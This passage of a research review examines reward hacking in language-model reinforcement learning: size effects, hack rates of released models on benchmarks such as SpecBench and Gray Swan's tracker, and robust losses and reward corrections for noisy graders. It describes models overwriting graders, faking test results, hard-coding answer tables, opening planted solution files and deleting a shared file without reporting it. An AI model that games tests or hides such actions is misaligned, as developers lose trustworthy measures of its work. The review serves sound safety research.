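Instruction tuning might also explain part of the increase from 48% to 65%. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, but the 7-billion-parameter model may have been the base version. When the team tested how well each model could explain the loopholes if asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter model in the size comparison scored 0.62. The base version of Qwen at that size also scored 0.62, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.74.

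Training time could also matter. The 14-billion-parameter model did not start hacking regularly until about step 164, so a smaller model that learned the same tricks somewhat more slowly could look safe at the end of a run of the same length.

### Less hacking in larger vision-language models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend in four Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could raise its reward by refusing harmless questions. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking:

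| Parameters | Hacking with the form-only reward | Hacking with the keyword reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

These rates may exaggerate the benefit of size, because a larger model would probably refuse fewer harmless questions even after training on correct reward. Yao and colleagues also compared each model with a same-size copy that had not had reinforcement learning, which is closer to measuring absorption. With the form-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. The largest model's quality loss was about a third smaller, while its hacking rate was 57% lower. Even at 32 billion parameters, 55% of responses were worse than those from the copy without reinforcement learning.

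The trend also depended on the training algorithm. In a more extreme test, the team gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away 1 point for anything else. With GRPO, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, a related algorithm, it was 67% to 68% at all three sizes. With DAPO, it fell from 67% at 2 billion to 46% at 8 billion.

### Predicting a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one

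*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of controlled experiments on two model sizes from one family. The team trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems in 325 runs, each with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the model could write its own test function, which the grader would use. In the others, the grader checked only the examples shown in the prompt. The team recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

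They then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem, hack it or do neither. It learned from ten runs of the smaller model how these probabilities change during training. To predict the larger model's behaviour, it needed only the training settings and that model's probabilities before training. Across eight settings, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11% on average. In one setting the error was exactly zero, probably because hacking did not become dominant before the run ended. Without that setting, the average error is 13%.

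The simulator has no term for model size, so its accuracy suggests that size affects onset mainly through what the model does before training. This is tentative because the evidence covers only two model sizes from one family. The model with the higher initial hacking rate does not necessarily reach onset first, because onset depends on which problems the model hacks and how training on those problems affects the rest.

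Deng and colleagues do not conclude that either model size is more prone to hacking. They found that hacking took over sooner when the model produced more responses per prompt or trained on easy problems first. They suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when fewer correct solutions compete with hacks.

Their results also show how much onset varies by chance. When the team used five runs of the larger model to predict the median onset in five others with the same settings, the average error was 24%. A comparison of two sizes with only one run each could therefore easily be wrong about which has the earlier onset.

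### Why size has opposite effects

One likely reason for the conflict is that some tricks are much harder to find than others. Every language model can refuse a question, so a larger Qwen3-VL model has no advantage in finding out that refusals earn reward. Faking a test result requires knowledge of the testing software, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model may lack.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* supports this distinction, but also shows that models do not always use the exploits they can find. The team fine-tuned four models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Qwen3-4B failed to find many kinds of exploit. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new ones when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, the smaller of the two, GPT-OSS-20B, still used exploits about 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3-32B.

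Small models can also learn to tamper with tests. One experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey trained Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, with a grader it could overwrite. The model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time.

Another likely factor is whether the model can do the task honestly. A larger model that solves most of its training tasks has less to gain from cheating, as the results on easy and hard mathematics problems suggest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately tried to make models hack. They got more consistent hacking, especially from the more capable models, after switching to problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly reports that most of the released models it tested hacked more as games became harder. Developers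 often give larger models harder tasks, which would remove much of the protection that greater skill provides.

Prior exposure to hacking can also matter more than size. Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. In one experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, and all four learned to hack under most settings. In another, the models learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models then learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did, so model family mattered more than size.

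Exposure to a flawed grader can have a lasting effect even after the hacking mostly stops. After their 14-billion-parameter model had begun to hack, Beigi and colleagues trained it with correct reward for 80 steps, which reduced its hacking rate from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed grader, regular hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Two models of the same size and current hacking rate can therefore respond very differently to the same loophole.

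### When only some tasks have a loophole

None of these experiments varies both model size and the share of tasks that have a loophole. In the experiments on Countdown puzzles and programming problems, every task had one. Real training sets probably contain some tasks with loopholes and some without. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks for AI agents, in which three leading models were asked to look for exploits and found them in 22% of tasks.

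A simple calculation shows why the share could change the effect of size. Suppose a trick always works on a share ε of tasks and never on the rest, and the model cannot tell which are which. It solves a share s of its honest attempts, and all tasks are equally difficult. With GRPO and large groups, the average advantage of a trick that is still rare is

average advantage = (ε − s) / √(s(1 − s))

The trick therefore spreads only if ε is greater than s. If 10% of tasks have the loophole, the trick's average advantage is 0.23 for a weak model that solves 5% of tasks and −0.80 for a stronger one that solves 50%. Training would therefore make the trick more common in the weak model and less common in the stronger one. If every task has the loophole, the trick spreads in both models.

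The stronger model loses this protection if it can recognize the tasks that have the loophole. On those tasks, the trick's advantage is √((1 − s)/s), or 1.0 for the stronger model and 4.4 for the weaker one, so the trick becomes more common in both. The protection also disappears if the model can tamper with the test and still submit an honest solution, because a failed attempt at tampering then doesn't reduce its reward.

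One result in Gupta and Joshi's survey is broadly consistent with this calculation. Egashira and colleagues planted a loophole that worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. The policy reached 86% accuracy with a correct grader, so trying to answer correctly could eventually earn more reward than exploiting the loophole.

If the calculation is right, experiments in which every task has a loophole miss one of the main ways that greater ability could protect a model. Larger models might hack more than smaller ones when every task is exploitable but less when only a tenth are, if they can't recognize which tasks are exploitable.

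## Comparisons of released models

Researchers have tested many more released models for reward hacking than they have trained with planted errors. These tests also cover the most capable models in use, while most controlled comparisons of size stop at 32 billion parameters. But developers trained their models on different tasks with different graders, so a difference between two released models can have many causes.

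### Gaps between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had AI agents build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. While working, the agents could run a set of visible tests, which checked each feature separately. The team then ran hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The specification required these combinations, so a program that fully met it would pass both sets. The team calculated

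gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller gaps, but no model had an average gap of zero. They plot this trend but don't give its slope. They write in their abstract that "smaller models" had larger gaps, but they ranked the models by MMLU score, not parameter count.

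Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates is almost the same as the share of hidden tests it failed. For example, if two models both pass 97% of the visible tests but pass 80% and 50% of the hidden tests, their gaps are 17 and 47 points. The trend may therefore show mainly that better models write better programs.

When the team inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models produced more such failures. These programs pass a flawed test without meeting the specification, but an agent can write them without any tendency to cheat.

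The clearest exploit was a "compiler" made of a 2,900-line table of stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The software around a model can therefore cause part of the gap between visible and hidden scores, and this software differed between models. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each ran in its developer's own coding tool, and the other six models ran in a third tool.

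Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, still had large gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. A very weak model can have no gap, because a program that does not work fails both sets of tests.

Reading the code can help separate cheating from poor programming. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model judge was good at detecting clear cases of hacking on shorter programming problems, and that hidden tests added little.

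### How task difficulty can make a model look honest

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code a task required, but task length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests the effect of difficulty more directly, using text games. While it plays, the model can browse a simulated file system where the researchers planted a solution file and a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug. The software records a hack whenever the model opens the solution or uses the bug. The researchers varied the difficulty of three games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each game had five difficulty levels, and they ran five models ten times at each level. Most of the models hacked more as the games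 became harder.

If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a stronger model will cheat less on any fixed set of tasks because it is stuck less often. Suppose two models never cheat on tasks they can solve and cheat on half of those they cannot. On the same 100 tasks, the stronger model can solve 90 and cheats on 5, while the weaker one can solve 60 and cheats on 20. The stronger model looks more honest because it cheats a quarter as often, but both respond to failure in the same way. If the stronger model were given 100 harder tasks and could solve only 60, it would also cheat on 20.

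A fairer comparison would adjust the difficulty until each model solved the same share of tasks honestly. This is easier with games of adjustable difficulty than with a fixed set of programming problems.

Models also hacked less when the hack was harder, for example because the solution file was deeper in the file system. A weak model may therefore look honest because it fails to find the loophole. It may also look dishonest because it exploits a bug by accident. The planted bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a model might do because it has lost track of the rules.

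Better players did not hack less overall. The researchers ran 12 models on 21 games, and hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In their results, the correlation between a model's hack rate and its win rate in games where it didn't hack is 0.33, or 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player. The games excluded from the win rates may have been the hardest ones, though.

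### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The tracker's front page gives the rates for GPT-6.2 and for Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, and Faisal reports the others:

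| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leading models is uncertain. But chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

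The scenarios also cover behavior other than fooling a grader. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The agent may have been careless about side effects rather than looking for a loophole, and those two faults could change differently with model size.

### Rankings that change with the test

GPT-5.4 had the lowest hack rate of the 12 models in the text games but the highest of five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. An automated monitor checked each run for forbidden actions, such as searching the internet for the answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives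 the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI found no clear trend in cheating with model ability, and concluded that training techniques have a substantial effect on it. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the cheating rates of the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart. The monitor could also miss some cheating.

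An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal with three models. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips or improve solutions to planning problems, and a run counted as hacking if the visible score improved but performance in realistic use did not. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate on the graphics programs (84.0%) and the lowest on the planning problems (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on the graphics programs (70.5%) and the highest on the planning problems (55.7%). The planning rates were uncertain because they came from only ten problems.

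A model's cheating rate depends on the conditions of the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt forbade cheating and warned of the consequences. Four models, however, cheated more under some of these warnings. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on early versions of one set of tasks. A comparison of model sizes on one test may therefore not hold on another.

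### Larger and smaller models from one developer

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. In the text games, GPT-5.4 had a hack rate of 8.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini, presumably the smaller model, had 10.0%. GPT-5.4 used the planted bugs in 7 of 25 runs (28%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 10 of 25 (40%), a difference of only three runs. In two-player games, only GPT-5.4 read or edited its opponent's instructions, each in just 2.9% of runs.

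In the games that had a solution file, GPT-5.4 won 60% and the mini model won only 34%, but neither model opened the file. The smaller model failed more often without cheating more in these games, so the comparison offers no good evidence of a size effect in either direction.

Other pairs are harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests, but their names don't show which is larger. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, but the developer may have changed the size, the training data, the graders and the safety training between versions.

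Reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's rate of exploits without changing its parameter count. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) that reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. The result does not show how much of the increase came from wrong reward, because reinforcement learning also makes models more persistent and better at using tools.

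### What these comparisons cannot show about absorption

Released models are hard to compare mainly because the share of faulty tasks in each model's training is unknown. Suppose each percentage point of faulty tasks adds two percentage points of cheating to a large model and one to a small model. If the large model's training had less than half the small model's share of faulty tasks, it would add less cheating, and a comparison could wrongly suggest that the large model absorbs less of the error.

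| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating after clean training | 1% | 3% |
| Faulty tasks in training | 2% | 10% |
| Cheating added by faulty tasks | 4 points | 10 points |
| Cheating in the released model | 5% | 13% |

The released large model cheats less than the small one, but it would absorb twice as much wrong reward if the same share of rewards were wrong for both. An outside tester would see only the last row of the table.

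In practice, the share of wrong reward could easily differ with model size. A developer may spend more on checking graders for its most expensive model, which would make large models look more resistant. It may also give that model longer and harder tasks, which are harder to grade correctly, and this would make large models look worse. Developers also repair graders at different times. A loophole that stays open for a week of training will have a different effect from one that stays open throughout, even if both count as one faulty task.

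A test also measures behaviour without showing where the model learned it. A model may have read about test tampering in its pretraining data, copied it from a larger model's outputs or earned reward for it. It can also discover a trick during the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games but with no training between them. They often played several games before first opening the solution file, and after that they almost always opened it again.

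Low cheating rates are equally ambiguous. The developer may have had accurate graders, or it may have trained the model to stop hacking. Hacking can return quickly after such training, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

### What developers would have to publish

Some developers already report on hacking. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has a section on reward hacking and evidence from training methods. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Anthropic has also tested Claude models with hidden tests, impossible problems and automated classifiers that detect hacks, but has not released the classifiers. Other researchers therefore cannot use these classifiers on other companies' models.

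A hacking rate would be better evidence of absorption if the developer also published an audit of its graders. The developer could check a random sample of training tasks by hand and report how many had faulty graders, separating wrong reference answers from loopholes that a model could reuse. It would also need to report how often the model exploited those loopholes during training, how often it earned reward for doing so, and when the developer repaired them. To compare models by size, readers would need each model's total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token.

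Measuring absorption would still require a copy of the model trained on clean rewards, which these figures would not provide. Training a second frontier model from scratch would be very expensive, but a developer could copy a model just before reinforcement learning and train the copy for a limited time with repaired graders. Doing this at two or three model sizes, with the same tasks and the same original graders, would hold the share of faulty tasks fixed even if the developer did not know the exact share. The smaller models would have to learn from their own responses during this stage, because training them on the largest model's outputs could pass on its hacks.

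## Robust losses and reward corrections

Developers who suspect that some labels or grades are wrong, but don't know which, can change how training uses all of them. Researchers working on image classifiers have developed losses that give unlikely labels less influence, and corrections that use the error rates to make the loss right on average. Other researchers have since adapted the corrections to preference data and reinforcement learning.

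### How strongly an unlikely label pulls

A classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probability it gives to a picture's labelled category. *Cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers and for fine-tuning language models, is −log p. Each training step raises the labelled category's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the increase is about ten times as large when p is 1% as when it is 90%. Once a network has learned the main patterns in the data, many of the labels to which it gives a low probability are wrong, and cross-entropy raises the scores of these wrong labels the most.

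*Mean absolute error* is 1 − p, apart from a constant factor, and its push is p(1 − p). *Generalized cross-entropy* lies between the two:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as its parameter q approaches 0 and is equivalent to mean absolute error when q is 1. Its gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model gives the label. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.7, the label has only 4% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy.

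| Probability of the label | Push from cross-entropy | Push from generalized cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Push from mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

The disadvantage is that a correct label on an unusual picture can also have a probability of 1%, and the loss treats it the same as a mistaken label. With two categories and a small, fixed learning rate, raising the probability of such a label from 1% to 50% takes about 7 times as many steps with generalized cross-entropy as with cross-entropy, and about 19 times as many with mean absolute error.

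Reinforcement learning already has a similar weakness and protection. If a policy is rewarded only for matching one reference answer, its expected reward is the probability p of that answer, so maximizing reward is the same as minimizing 1 − p. GRPO also divides by the reward's standard deviation, which makes the push √(p(1 − p)) in large groups. For a reference answer with a probability of 1%, that is a tenth of the push from cross-entropy. Robust losses are therefore more useful in fine-tuning, where a wrong answer has its full effect even if the model would almost never produce it.

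### When a loss tolerates wrong labels

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* gives sufficient conditions for a loss to be tolerant of label noise. The main one is that the losses for all K possible labels of an item add up to a constant, whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error meets this condition because the values of 1 − p over the K labels always add up to K − 1.

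To see why this helps, suppose a share ε of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other categories. The average loss on the noisy labels is then

noisy loss = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × clean loss + a constant

The same predictions minimize both losses as long as the factor in brackets is positive, which with ten categories means that fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Generalized cross-entropy meets the condition only approximately. With q = 0.7, its losses over the ten categories add up to between 11.4 and 12.9, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

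This result concerns the average over unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out memorization. A network large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, can reduce its mean absolute error on the training set to zero. Any protection then comes from the small gradients that unlikely labels produce, which may delay memorization until training stops.

Mean absolute error also works poorly on preference data. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that all of them do. A reward model trained this way would learn which response is better but not by how much.

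### Correcting the loss with known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), took a different approach for tasks with two categories. They assumed that labels flip at random, at a rate that can differ between the categories, and showed how to turn any loss into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. If both categories have the same flip rate ε, the corrected loss is

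corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the observed label − ε × loss for the other label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of 90%. Its clean cross-entropy loss is 0.11. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the observed label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong. The weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, which equals the clean loss of 0.11 when calculated with unrounded values. Neither corrected value is accurate on its own, and the method works only because the errors cancel over many similar items.

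An alternative, the *forward* correction, adjusts the predictions instead of the loss. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.9 and a fifth of labels flip, the adjusted probability of observing that label is 0.74. Training compares the observed labels with this adjusted probability. With enough data, the unadjusted prediction then approaches the true probability.

### Robust DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each response by the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the original model's probability. If h is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

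L(chosen, rejected) = −log[1/(1 + e^(−βh))]

where β controls how closely the policy stays to the original model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the earlier correction to this loss:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Let L₁ be the ordinary loss with the pair in the right order and L₂ the loss with the order swapped. The label is right with probability 1 − ε and swapped with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

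[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)L₁ − εL₂) + ε((1 − ε)L₂ − εL₁)] / (1 − 2ε)

The L₂ terms cancel. The L₁ terms add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L₁, or (1 − 2ε)L₁, so the average is L₁, the clean loss.

A common alternative, conservative DPO, uses label smoothing. Unlike robust DPO, it adds the second loss instead of subtracting it, and does not divide by 1 − 2ε. This lowers the model's confidence, which the flipped labels have already lowered. If the true preference is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, then with plentiful data ordinary DPO would learn 0.74, conservative DPO 0.64, and robust DPO 0.9.

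Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they randomly flipped 40% of the preferences in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO (which uses label smoothing) and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. When they trained a reward model and then optimized a policy with PPO, the average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. Label smoothing helped with PPO but hurt with DPO. The task was easy enough for the best methods to almost reach the maximum reward.

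In a second test, they used human preferences between chatbot responses without adding errors. They did not know the real error rate, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the starting model:

| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

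The gain over DPO was larger for the larger model, but the models come from different families and the team used a different judge for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Their theory does contain a measure of size. In a simplified policy with d adjustable parameters, trained on n pairs, the estimation error is at most proportional to

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

The limit grows with d, but label errors multiply it by the same factor for any d. When 40% of the labels are flipped, that factor is 5, so making up for the errors would take 25 times as much data. But for neural networks, the limit does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

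Robust DPO could also make memorization worse. For any single pair, the robust loss falls without limit as the model's preference for the labelled response grows. A model that can fit each pair separately, and trains on the pairs many times, could therefore keep strengthening its preference for the wrong response in pairs with flipped labels. The film-review runs went through the data only about 1.6 times, which left little opportunity for this.

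### Correcting the reward

The same idea applies to a pass-or-fail grader. Correct responses earn 1 − FN on average and wrong ones earn FP, so subtracting FP from every reward and dividing by J, the difference between the two, restores the averages to 1 and 0:

corrected reward = (r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN)

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. A correct program then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a broken one receives 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

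Under GRPO, this correction has no effect. It multiplies every reward by a positive constant a and adds a constant b. The group's mean changes from m to am + b and its standard deviation from s to as, so the advantage becomes

(ar + b − am − b)/(as) = (r − m)/s

which is the original advantage. If three of eight programs pass, for example, each pass gets an advantage of 1.29 with or without the correction. The error rates can even differ between prompts, because GRPO normalizes each group separately. The correction changes the result only if the rates differ among responses to the same prompt, or if 1 − FP − FN is negative, which reverses the sign of every advantage.

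El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also point out this cancellation. One way to avoid it is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. The correction then divides every advantage by J, which makes each one 43% larger in the example, where J is 0.7.

But if the developer uses one pair of error rates for all prompts, this correction is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged, raising the learning rate by 43% and weakening the KL penalty by 30%. This helps when the penalty would otherwise hold back a policy trained on a weakened reward signal, but the developer could get the same benefit by tuning those two settings, without knowing the error rates.

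For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under correct grading. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part they expect grading errors to have added. With three passes in eight, errors account for 0.291 of the 0.547 variance. Dividing by the square root of the remainder gives advantages of 1.77 and −1.06, instead of 1.29 and −0.77.

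The estimate is unreliable in small groups. If only one of the eight programs passes, the estimate is negative, because the grader would pass more than one on average even if all eight were broken. The team therefore sets a small positive minimum. If that minimum is very low, the one program that passed gets an enormous advantage, even though it may well be a false positive.

### Backward and forward corrections

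*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections. The backward correction removes the bias from the observed reward and requires both error rates. The corrected reward becomes noisy when the grader is poor. For example, if J is 0.1, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 10, so one grading mistake has a large effect.

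Their forward correction reweights the terms of the policy gradient and requires only the false negative rate. One rate can be enough if each pass gets a weight of FN and each fail a weight of −(1 − FN), which are 0.1 and −0.9 with the example's rates. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, while a wrong one averages 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. Training therefore pushes down wrong responses and on average leaves correct ones alone, which makes the correct ones relatively more likely. The false positive rate affects only how strongly wrong responses are pushed down.

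These weights are the original rewards minus 0.9, so subtracting the group's mean would undo the correction. Gupta and Joshi explain that this is why corrections have to come after GRPO's normalization.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some answers that the rule-based grader rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. The method is practical for mathematics, where rule-based graders' errors are mostly false negatives. On one standard test, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

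### Reported gains

Cai and colleagues ran an experiment where the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, and the forward correction raised their model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems, using reward models as graders. To estimate the graders' error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with Dr. GRPO and this reward model, the largest gain they found with a real grader. The other three gains on mathematics were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems,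 the two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than answers with altered numbers, so the estimated false positive rates could be too low.

The results for ordinary GRPO also show how much chance may contribute. In three comparisons with Qwen3-0.6B, the team included a version that corrected the rewards but still divided by their standard deviation. By their own reasoning, this should be identical to using no correction:

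| Grader | No correction | Reward correction that GRPO cancels | Reward and variance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

In the second row, the two versions that should be identical differ by 3.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues take the lower score as evidence that correcting the reward alone does harm, but their algebra implies that the advantages did not change. The gap must come from random variation or some other difference between the runs, and it is larger than any of the gains from the full correction (2.2 to 2.8 points). The full correction scored higher in all three rows, which is encouraging, but the evidence for gains of this size is weak without repeated runs.

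With planted errors and Dr. GRPO, corrected training sometimes did better than training on clean reward. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction and 65.7% with clean reward. Undoing the errors cannot explain why corrected training did better than clean training, so the team suggests that the correction also acts as regularization.

### Tests on wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang also tested whether better algorithms could prevent the loss of accuracy from wrong reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half the reference answers wrong and compared ordinary GRPO with five alternatives:

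- Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation
- truncated importance sampling, which adjusts for differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them
- DAPO, which skips groups with identical grades and sets separate upper and lower limits for clipping
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to the advantages
- the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, using the true error rates

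None of the five methods gained more than 2 points over GRPO on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean answers. They also did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts. Only the forward correction addresses wrong grades directly, so the results for the other four mainly show that general stability improvements were not enough.

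Zhu and Kang then tried the forward correction on the human errors in their database-query dataset, with the same five large models. Accuracy was 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with corrected data, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points lower under ordinary GRPO. The correction therefore did not help consistently, and it made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse.

### Why one error rate is not enough

The corrections assume that grading errors are independent of the prompt, but wrong reference answers violate this assumption. In the earlier example with a J of 0.35, half the references were wrong, and 30% of wrong responses to those problems matched the wrong reference. Over all problems, FN is therefore 0.5 and FP is 0.15, so the backward correction turns a pass into a reward of 2.43 and a fail into a reward of −0.43.

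| Response | Corrected reward, right reference | Corrected reward, wrong reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.43 | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, averaged over all wrong responses | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

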